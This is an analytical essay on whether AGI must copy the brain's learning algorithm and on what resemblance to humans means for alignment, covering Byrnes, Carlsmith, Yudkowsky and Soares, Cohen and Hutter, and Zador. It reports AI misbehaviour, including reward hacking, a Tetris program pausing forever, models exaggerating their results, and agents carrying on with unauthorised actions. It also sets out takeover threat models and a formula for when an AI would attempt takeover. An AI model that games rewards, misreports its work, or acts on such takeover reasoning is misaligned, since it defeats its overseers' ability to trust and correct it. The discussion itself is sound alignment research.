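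David Wack, a researcher at the University at Buffalo, denies that size was the main change. In *Beyond scaling* (2026), he divides mammalian intelligence into four levels (rodent, primate, human and cetacean) and argues that each has a different architecture for sending feedback signals through the brain. In nine of ten mammalian species, the density of ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals, follows a common rule based on neuron size. Human neurons are the exception. They have fewer channels than expected, and Wack thinks this saves energy for long-distance connections, but what the brain does with the saved energy is a matter of interpretation. His theory also assumes that brains use something like backpropagation, which neuroscientists have not established.

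Language models are evidence against Yudkowsky's early view. A single generic network, trained mostly by one method on one kind of task, learned to do things that he thought would need careful design of many parts. A defender could say that training built those parts inside the network. Claude's separate features for estimating a sum and finding its last digit are a small example. This would support his view that minds have specialised parts, though engineers would not have to design them.

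### Whether the brain's algorithm is more powerful

The second premise matters most, but Byrnes has not published a full defence of it. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that he won't argue the point there. In 2026 he told a critic that parts of his case were scattered across various posts and that he had no plans to put them together.

Byrnes's best evidence is human history. People today have essentially the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. Since then, humans have developed mathematics, biology and nuclear weapons without an outside engineer enlarging their brains or giving them better training data. Language models have also improved enormously, but mainly because people kept changing how they built and trained the models. Byrnes thinks humans can make this progress without outside help because, in any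 subject, they generate ideas, reject the bad ones and permanently build on the rest.

One critic answered that a human brain is of little use for science without years of upbringing. He knew of many brilliant people with little schooling, but none who had grown up without other people. Byrnes replied that deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in schools from the late 1970s, created a new sign language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. He agreed that a brain-like program would need a suitable environment, but thought toy blocks and internet access would probably be enough.

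The Nicaraguan case is impressive, but the longer history supports his argument less than it first seems to. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so for roughly the first 88,000 of those 100,000 years, people with the same learning algorithm invented neither farming nor science. Something besides the algorithm must have made the difference, such as larger populations, trade or, later, writing. Machines can use some of these too. A group of language models that kept good records and tested each other's ideas might accumulate knowledge even if no model's weights ever changed.

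Whether brains or language models learn more efficiently depends on the measure. People need far fewer words than language models to learn a language, and they keep what they learn for years. But Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, said in a passage quoted by throwup238 on Hacker News that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, with at most a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion. Hinton suggested that it might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". The model stores more in each connection, although the brain learns more from each example. Brains evolved with few examples to learn from and neurons to spare, whereas developers have had plenty of examples but a limited number of artificial neurons.

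Beren Millidge, one of the researchers behind prospective configuration, has written that machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, language models and brains may be two versions of the same kind of learner, and the important differences between them would be in training and memory. That would rule out the second premise but not the first.

### LeCun's and Sutton's objections

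Two other prominent critics of language models also expect a new approach, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued that a system which writes one token after another will eventually go wrong. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and no later token can repair the damage, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

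(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent is wrong. Models that write out long working often go back and correct mistakes, and they can produce correct proofs far longer than this calculation would allow. LeCun's other objection has held up better. He thinks that a system needs a model of the physical world so that it can choose actions by predicting their consequences, and that text contains too little information to learn one. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said he doubted that even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models could answer such questions within about a year, so at least that example was wrong, though handling real objects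 is a much harder test of the same idea.

Richard Sutton objects that language models learn from what people did instead of from the consequences of their own actions. In his 2025 conversation with Patel, he argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world, and that a model without a goal has no way to tell whether it said the right thing. He thought that researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a small addition. Training with verifiable rewards partly answers his objection, since a model trying to prove a theorem has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. But it gets this feedback only during training, while a squirrel gets it all the time.

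LeCun's and Sutton's arguments give little support to the claim that AGI must copy the cortex. The networks LeCun prefers learn by gradient descent, and the methods Sutton favours have already worked in systems very unlike people, such as AlphaZero. Both agree with Byrnes that language models lack something important, but the missing part could resemble the brain only in that brains have it too.

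### What AI had done by December 2026

The best evidence that machines don't need a brain-like algorithm comes from mathematics. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for over 25 years, held that the time needed must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis that month.

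It is hard to call this imitation, because many published results assumed that the hypothesis was true, and a model that only reproduced what experts thought would have been led away from the answer. In November, AI was also used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody had found the brain's algorithm even though companies were spending billions on AI. He said that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time, even when the solution turns out to be elegant. The comparison still works, but he also expected language models to help with the search for new kinds of AI only in the way that software libraries and search engines do. A language model that can settle famous open problems seems to be a different kind of tool.

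METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided more direct evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models add little to intellectual work. However, the estimate concerns progress on tasks with clear goals, and developing a new kind of AI might require something else.

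Epoch AI tested that kind of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

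This supports Byrnes's prediction that language models will always be worse than people at inventing new kinds of AI. It is weaker evidence that the models fall short of human level, because they were compared with a method that succeeded. Most researchers, given the same task and budget, would probably not have matched it either. A fairer test would compare the models with a group of ordinary researchers, including those whose ideas fail.

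Byrnes also observes that a person can work out how to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, without anyone designing a new brain for them, and he expects real AGI to do the same. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It is not a specialised robotics system, and although its success rate is well short of reliable, it is much higher than LeCun's argument about text would lead one to expect. A fuller test of Byrnes's claim would measure how much a model improves over several hours of practice.

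Forecasters who expected language models to lead to AGI have also been only partly right. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median estimates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%.

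### Jagged ability

A system that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but fails at four in ten robot tasks has what researchers call *jagged* ability. The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who gave management consultants tasks with or without GPT-4. Consultants who used the model worked faster and better on tasks that suited it, but were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to get the right answer on a similar-looking task that didn't. They couldn't easily tell in advance which kind of task they had.

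Human abilities are uneven too, though people's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of AI systems. Most people can load a dishwasher, but nobody can do arithmetic as fast as a calculator. We tend not to notice this unevenness because we designed our jobs and exams around it.

Because of jaggedness, there is no obvious moment at which a machine becomes human-level. One could require it to match people on average, on most tasks or on every task, and the dates might be years apart. Even a high score on most tasks can be misleading if the tasks form part of a longer job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one of them does. A person gets each step right 95% of the time. A machine gets 18 of them right 99% of the time, but is weak at the other two:

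| | Success on each of 18 steps | Success on each of 2 steps | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 95% | 36% |
| Machine | 99% | 50% | 21% |
| Machine, after perfecting its strengths | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Machine, after improving its weaknesses | 99% | 80% | 53% |

The first machine outperforms the person on nine-tenths of the steps but does worse at the whole job. Perfecting the steps it already does well hardly helps, but a moderate improvement in its two weak steps takes it well past the person. Someone who looked only at finished jobs would see this as a sudden leap.

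Byrnes's position depends on whether the abilities AI is weakest in are missing or just improving slowly. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announces the revision of his series, distinguishes "book smarts" from planning and carrying out long projects independently, and says that benchmarks mostly measure book smarts. If a few missing abilities of the second kind limit everything else, then rising scores on other abilities are weak evidence of how close AGI is. But if those abilities are also improving, just more slowly, developers may not need a new algorithm to reach human level.

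### Whether the claim can still be tested

Byrnes has changed how he describes the limits of language models. His April 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* discussed the view that they would level off before they transformed the world, and at the end of 2025 he still expected them to level off "any day now". In June 2026 he said he regretted the word "plateau". He explained that chess programs get better every year without getting any closer to taking over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that matter more.

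The new version, that language models will always lack some important abilities, is more careful than predicting a plateau but harder to refute. A plateau would show up on a graph, but no success would refute the new version unless its defenders say beforehand which abilities they mean. Byrnes names some, including running a company without help and inventing a new kind of AI, so his claim is testable. It would be easier to test if he also named smaller achievements that he expects language models never to reach.

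Byrnes's theory also predicts little warning before a brain-like system arrives. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that, for an AI that doesn't learn mainly by imitation, becoming useful at all is only slightly easier than becoming superintelligent. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. Brain-inspired programs have done nothing impressive so far, as he would expect, but one would also expect this if there were no simple algorithm to find.

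Some results would still be informative:

| Claim | What would count strongly against it |
|---|---|
| Language models can't build up a field or a large company without help | A group of them that does so over several years, with nobody setting their tasks or retraining them |
| The brain's algorithm is far more powerful | A faithful working simulation of the cortex that needs as much data as a language model |
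| No new learning algorithm is necessary | Years of larger investment with little progress on long, independent projects |

Another possibility is that a language model invents the brain-like algorithm. Byrnes doubts it, but says it wouldn't matter much to his concerns about what comes next. It would, however, refute part of his argument that general intelligence needs such an algorithm, because he thinks language models can't invent new kinds of AI as well as people can.

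General intelligence may also combine features of language models and brain-like learners. *My research agenda and work* argues that the most likely route to AI able to control the future is a language model with added systems for lasting learning and for managing its own plans, though something like Byrnes's brain-like AI could overtake this approach. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested starting instead with a brain-like learner and giving it far more training by imitation than any human gets.

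It isn't clear whether such a hybrid would prove Byrnes right. He allows for an algorithm "similar" to the brain's, and if every system that keeps learning and plans for itself counts as similar, the third premise is true almost by definition. It is a claim about engineering only if "similar" describes the method a system uses and not just what it can do. A language model that updated its weights every night by backpropagation would keep learning, as the brain does, but nobody has shown that it would learn by a similar method.

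## What resemblance to humans means for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want. An AI may be generally intelligent without having human motives. AlphaZero became superb at chess without motives like ours, and Byrnes thinks engineers could give a brain-like learner almost any drives. If human motives did come with general intelligence, alignment would be much easier, because any machine able to run a company would also care about its customers and staff. Otherwise, a machine has to get that concern from the human behaviour it imitates or from the rewards its developers choose.

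### The argument from alien motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will end up with motives alien to us, and that this will be fatal. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates their case roughly as follows:

1. Anything like current training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour.
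2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, could take over the world and get what it wants.

So if anyone builds superintelligence by such methods, almost everything people value will be lost.

A powerful AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal to its limit could create a world that is worthless to us. A standard example is an AI that values everything people value except variety. It might work out the best possible hour of life and repeat it for ever.

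Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but the people it produced invented condoms and ice cream. Someone who watched our ancestors before they had such technology could hardly have predicted what they would do with it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. Our ancestors could not have evolved a desire for genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. A system can understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that early understanding makes caring more likely. He also complains that pessimists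 treat every strange act by an AI as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that it would be disastrous to let an AI with slightly wrong goals reshape the universe, but he argues that nobody needs to build an AI to do that. Developers can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He thinks such an AI could be safe even if its motives were quite strange.

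This approach relies more on how the AI judges its own actions than on which distant outcomes it wants. A person with a strict rule against lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone who instead wanted to minimise lying would tell one lie to prevent five, and might seek power over others to keep them honest. The strict rule gives much less reason to seek power because it covers only the person's own present conduct.

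Such a rule may also work if the AI's version of it differs a little from ours. Suppose one AI cares about honesty, and another cares about a slightly different property that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Both behave honestly throughout training, but they would disagree about some odd cases. Caring about schmonesty is dangerous only if the AI meets a situation where the difference between the two concepts leads it to seek power. Honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we don't usually conclude from this that one of them will betray us.

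Carlsmith's main precedent is the image classifier. Changes to a photograph that no person would notice can fool a classifier, so it evidently doesn't recognise cats as we do, but it can still label most new photographs correctly. He thinks recognising forbidden actions is a similar task. Wanting a particular future is more like trying to make the most cat-like image possible, which would push a slightly wrong concept of a cat to an extreme.

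Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. If each of 300 drives independently had a 1% chance of being open-ended in this way, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The AI could always satisfy that drive a little more with more resources, so it would have some reason to take over.

Carlsmith replies that the AI might have stronger reasons not to. In a simplified version of his account, an AI will attempt a takeover if

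pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is the AI's ambition (how much it wants the power), F is how much it dreads failing, I is its aversion to taking over as such, and S is its satisfaction with the best peaceful option. Suppose A is 100, F is 50, I is 20 and S is 30. With a 20% chance of success, the left side is 20 − 40 − 20 = −40, so the AI doesn't try. With a 95% chance, it is 95 − 2.5 − 20 = 72.5, so the AI does try. If I were 80 instead of 20, the left side would be 12.5 at the same 95% chance, which is less than S, so the AI wouldn't try.

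According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume an AI so dominant that it would risk or lose almost nothing by taking over, in which case a little ambition is enough to make it try. He is more concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could do much useful safety research and whose options people can still restrict. Developers might also be able to raise S cheaply. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader. Developers could give it that score as long as they hadn't caught it behaving dangerously. This would work for modest drives but not for open-ended ones, which by definition can't be satisfied.

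It is hard to give an AI the right degree of aversion to lying. If the aversion is too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may focus so much on reducing the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie that it stops being useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that the aversion should be strong but finite.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Carlsmith's argument is weakest at the point where an AI moves from situations in which it couldn't take over to situations in which it could. His plan for getting it safely across is to:

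1. train it to follow instructions where it has no real chance of going rogue
2. make sure that it isn't behaving well there only to mislead its developers
3. study how its behaviour generalises until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions where it could go rogue
4. give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

His earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why nobody can safely test the result directly. To find out whether an AI will reject a real chance to take over, developers have to give it one, and if it accepts, they can't try again.

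The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring here. Ordinary photographs aren't chosen to fool a classifier, but an AI that is trying hard to make money will search for profitable plans, including harmful ones that it fails to recognise as forbidden. Suppose it wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. If it comes across 100 harmful plans, it has a 99% chance of rejecting them all. But if it generates 100,000, it will accept about ten, and if harmful plans are the most profitable, it will choose one of those ten. Carlsmith discusses this danger, which researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem, and grants that his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't solve it.

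He does suggest ways to make the change of situation less abrupt. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no way to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI can't tell which tasks they will check, a dangerous task looks to it just like the ones it trained on. This is a good answer as long as the people or AIs checking the work can recognise bad behaviour, which becomes harder as the work goes beyond what they understand.

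Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument. They have a case that slightly wrong goals are disastrous when a system pursues them to the limit, but he has seen no comparable case that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to a seizure of power. So alien motives don't guarantee disaster, but that is far from making them safe. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives, and he hopes that earlier AIs will help find an alternative. He does ask for one resemblance to humans, arguing in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that it is important for AIs to do philosophy as people do.

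### Where present models get their decency

Byrnes is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about future AI, but he thinks the optimists are largely right about recent language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes much of these models' decency to pretraining. People who are kind in human writing usually aren't scheming, so a model that learns to produce the same behaviour tends to be kind without scheming too.

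He illustrates what later training does with three pie charts. These invented percentages follow the same pattern:

| Stage | Nice, and stays nice | Nice until betrayal pays | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 40% | 4% | 56% |
| After training on preferences | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| After training with verifiable rewards | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Human raters prefer nice answers, but they can't tell lasting niceness from niceness that ends when betrayal becomes advantageous. Training on their preferences therefore doubles both kinds and leaves the ratio between them at ten to one. Verifiable rewards favour whatever succeeds, including cheating that the automatic check misses, so the ratio in the table falls to two to one.

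Byrnes's evidence for this last change is fairly thin. He relies partly on a general argument about what selection for success rewards, and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones did. He also accepts that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and that developers will presumably fix these. He thinks developers make models more competent but less decent. They can reduce how much decency is lost for a given gain in competence, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid the loss entirely.

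A brain-like system, as Byrnes imagines it, would not become decent by imitating people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but it would not come to want to queue or care whether the man got any. Everything it wanted would come from its reward function, which programmers have to write in code, and learners are good at finding loopholes in code. For example, one Tetris-playing program paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to treat people as it treats any other complicated part of its surroundings, unless somebody works out how to make kindness rewarding in itself.

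### Whether imitation is safe

If a model's decency comes from human text, developers might be safest training models only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter defend this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, a highly advanced one should be very unlikely to do this.

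They then answer several opposing arguments, including one they trace to Yudkowsky. To predict people really well, a model may have to decide what to think about, so it might develop an inner agent whose goal is accurate prediction. That agent might try to take over, because total control over humanity would give it more resources for making predictions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the inner agent would have no reason to believe it could affect the outside world. Its choices have only ever changed the course of a calculation, and its goal is fulfilled once that calculation produces a prediction. It may know a great deal about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But to plan a takeover, it would also need a theory of how its choices could influence events on Earth. Its experience would not support such a theory, because everything it has observed fits the simpler theory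 that its choices affect only the calculation.

That is a good reply to the story about an inner agent, but the main argument has a gap. One reason no human has gained total control over humanity is that none has been able to. A faithful imitation of a person, running as a million fast copies, would be in a situation no person has ever faced, so the training data contains no examples of what people would do in it. The argument also covers only imitation, but developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Cohen and Hutter think some other kinds of AI are dangerous, so they could accept Byrnes's account of what that later training does.

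### Engineering social drives

If Byrnes is right that AGI will be brain-like, developers can't rely on imitation and will have to put concern for people into the reward function. His 2026 essay *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers what reward function to use if someone has already discovered the brain's learning algorithm. He starts from two human drives, which he traces to his proposed circuit for compassion and spite. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant to think that someone you admire thinks well of you.

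He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. However, in his theory, sympathy works by briefly simulating another person's feelings, so a system that could never feel spite might simulate a spiteful person badly. He suggests that an AGI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful system. If an AGI wanted only for people to feel pleasure, it might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward prevents such behaviour in humans, because it leads people to take pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of what others want. He thinks an AGI would need both drives in the right proportion, but he doesn't know what that proportion is.

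He discusses three ways in which the plan could fail:

- The AGI might sympathise with the wrong things. People's social instincts respond to faces, voices and touch, and people disagree about whether to care about flies. An AGI might ignore humans or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Its good conduct might depend on the risk of getting caught. An AGI that could deceive everyone without being found out would then have no reason to be honest.
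- Its desire for people to feel pleasure might slowly wear down its respect for their wishes, for example by gradually changing social norms until they permit what it wants.

Byrnes tentatively thinks that pride can survive without the fear of exposure. He says he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he is right. He infers that he cares mainly about living up to his self-image. He knows this is only his own introspection, and concludes only that some such motives are robust and that they don't arise automatically.

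Byrnes thinks an AGI that wanted a person's approval would probably learn to seem honest to that person, because seeming honest earns approval. To make an AGI honest, he would therefore rather give it a strong dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. In people like himself, he thinks, these grow into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", whose job would be to advise people on the dangers of more powerful AI. He prefers this plan to the alternatives he has considered, but says he hates it and expects it to fail.

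One reason is a dilemma about when to stop training an AGI's motives. If people keep correcting its sense of what is honest, they will eventually misjudge new situations, and it will learn their mistakes. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but points out that human societies already live with the same problem.

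A commenter on the essay proposed making AIs safe through a trait that few people have to the same degree, an extreme aversion to risk. Suppose an AI values x dollars at

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

The AI values a guaranteed $500 at 0.993 and owning the entire universe at 1. It would therefore choose the $500 over a 90% chance of taking over, which it values at 0.9. Byrnes replied that the same preference could make its advice useless. Suppose the AI is guaranteed $500 for a reassuring plan that won't work, but has only a 90% chance of $500 for an honest plan, because people may reject it. It values the honest plan at only about 0.89, so it would offer the reassuring one, even if disaster follows.

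### A few built-in wants

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also thinks that AI safety should borrow from the brain's system of drives. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), he argues that in animals, a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger thinking system. He distinguishes knowing that an action is harmful, which only requires some internal representation of the harm, from caring, which requires acting differently because of it. AI agents have sometimes written that an action was unauthorised and then carried on with it, which fits his definition of knowing without caring.

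The distinction between a model's knowledge and its goals is useful because researchers can test it. They can look for the model's representation of harm, change it, and see whether the model acts differently. The distinction also explains why more learning alone won't make a model safe, since learning may add to the model's knowledge without changing its goals.

Hunger is a good example of lasting control because it drives people to eat whether they have never heard of calories or have studied nutrition for decades. The brain has a small set of such drives, but they may be quite complicated. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) attributes the unusual variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem to the division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. If that is right, the steering subsystem is small but intricate, and engineers may not be able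 to replace it with a few lines of code.

A want can also continue to control behaviour and still have results its designer didn't intend. Our taste for sugar has lasted, but it now makes many people ill because sweets are far easier to get than when it evolved. Zador's proposal addresses how to make a machine's wants last. Developers would still have to choose wants that remain good when circumstances change, which is the problem Byrnes is working on.

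### A dilemma about resemblance

One alignment researcher argued in 2023 that human-level AI will be hard to handle whether or not it works as people do. He counted an AI as working like people if it shares most of the hidden sources of human ability, regardless of superficial traits such as anger or slow arithmetic. In his view, such an AI could become far more capable very quickly, while any other human-level AI will be hard for people to understand and therefore hard to align.

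The case for rapid growth is that a human-like mind in a computer would escape many human limits. Its owners could enlarge it, copy its most productive habits of thought to ten thousand other minds, and let it learn from projects that last longer than a human life. It could also combine more ideas. Doubling the number of ideas a mind holds from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs it can form, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

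However, most pairs of ideas are worthless, and somebody still has to test the promising ones, often with experiments that take as long as before. Developers can also copy and enlarge language models, so the danger of rapid growth isn't confined to human-like systems. The more serious problem is that an AGI could share the sources of human ability without sharing human drives. The brain-like AGI that Byrnes fears could grow very quickly and still care nothing for people. In his scenario, other groups would also build one within a year or two, quite possibly within months, which would leave little time to correct mistakes.

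The claim that an unfamiliar mind is hard to understand rests on the idea that people understand each other by consulting their own minds. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so I can make sense of what you do with one by thinking about what I would do. That method fails with a system whose concepts play quite different roles in its thinking. We could still learn its habits by watching it, but it might behave differently in new situations.

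Researchers can understand an AI without sympathy of this sort. No person adds 36 and 59 as Claude does, yet Anthropic's researchers worked out its method by examining and changing the model's internal activity. Predicting what a model will do with great power would be much harder than explaining one short calculation. Carlsmith would add that developers need to understand an AI only well enough to predict what it will do in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. The dilemma's author accepts that familiarity with a system's behaviour can be enough while its circumstances stay the same, but he thinks a powerful mind will go through many changes. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how far those changes will take an AI from anything its developers have tested.

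The author acknowledges that the two possibilities are also extremes. Present language models use many human concepts, which makes them easier to understand, but they sometimes process those concepts in ways no person does. A system with this mixture could reduce both dangers or combine them, depending on which features it shares with humans.

### Whether people are a good model

An obvious objection to all the proposals to copy human motives is that people lie, start wars and abuse power. Byrnes answers that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably are too, and that if humans aren't, we are doomed whatever we build.

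This shows that human-like motives could be good enough, but what holds for humanity may not hold for a single machine. Human societies have achieved what they have partly because nobody in them is all-powerful. Rivals, courts and elections restrain bad rulers, and death eventually removes them. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore. But Lee led a small country among larger ones, and it is easier to name rulers whom power made worse.

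The objection also counts against the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to AI. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for expecting slightly wrong values to lead to disaster would also apply to the small differences between people's values. On that reasoning, you couldn't safely let your closest friend optimise the universe. He adds that the classic argument for AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect values, since power would help it achieve good ends too. If so, making an AI's goals more human doesn't remove the need to limit what it can do.

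Engineers would have some advantages over parents and voters, since they could leave out spite, aim for the honest end of the human range, and test a system many times before trusting it. Byrnes wants to study how genes make some adults more truthful or considerate than others, hoping to learn which settings to choose. But copying an AI removes a protection that human variety provides. If one person in a hundred would abuse great power, a thousand people would include about ten abusers and 990 others who could resist them. If a thousand copies of an AI were modelled on one randomly chosen person, there would be a 1% chance that all of them were abusers.
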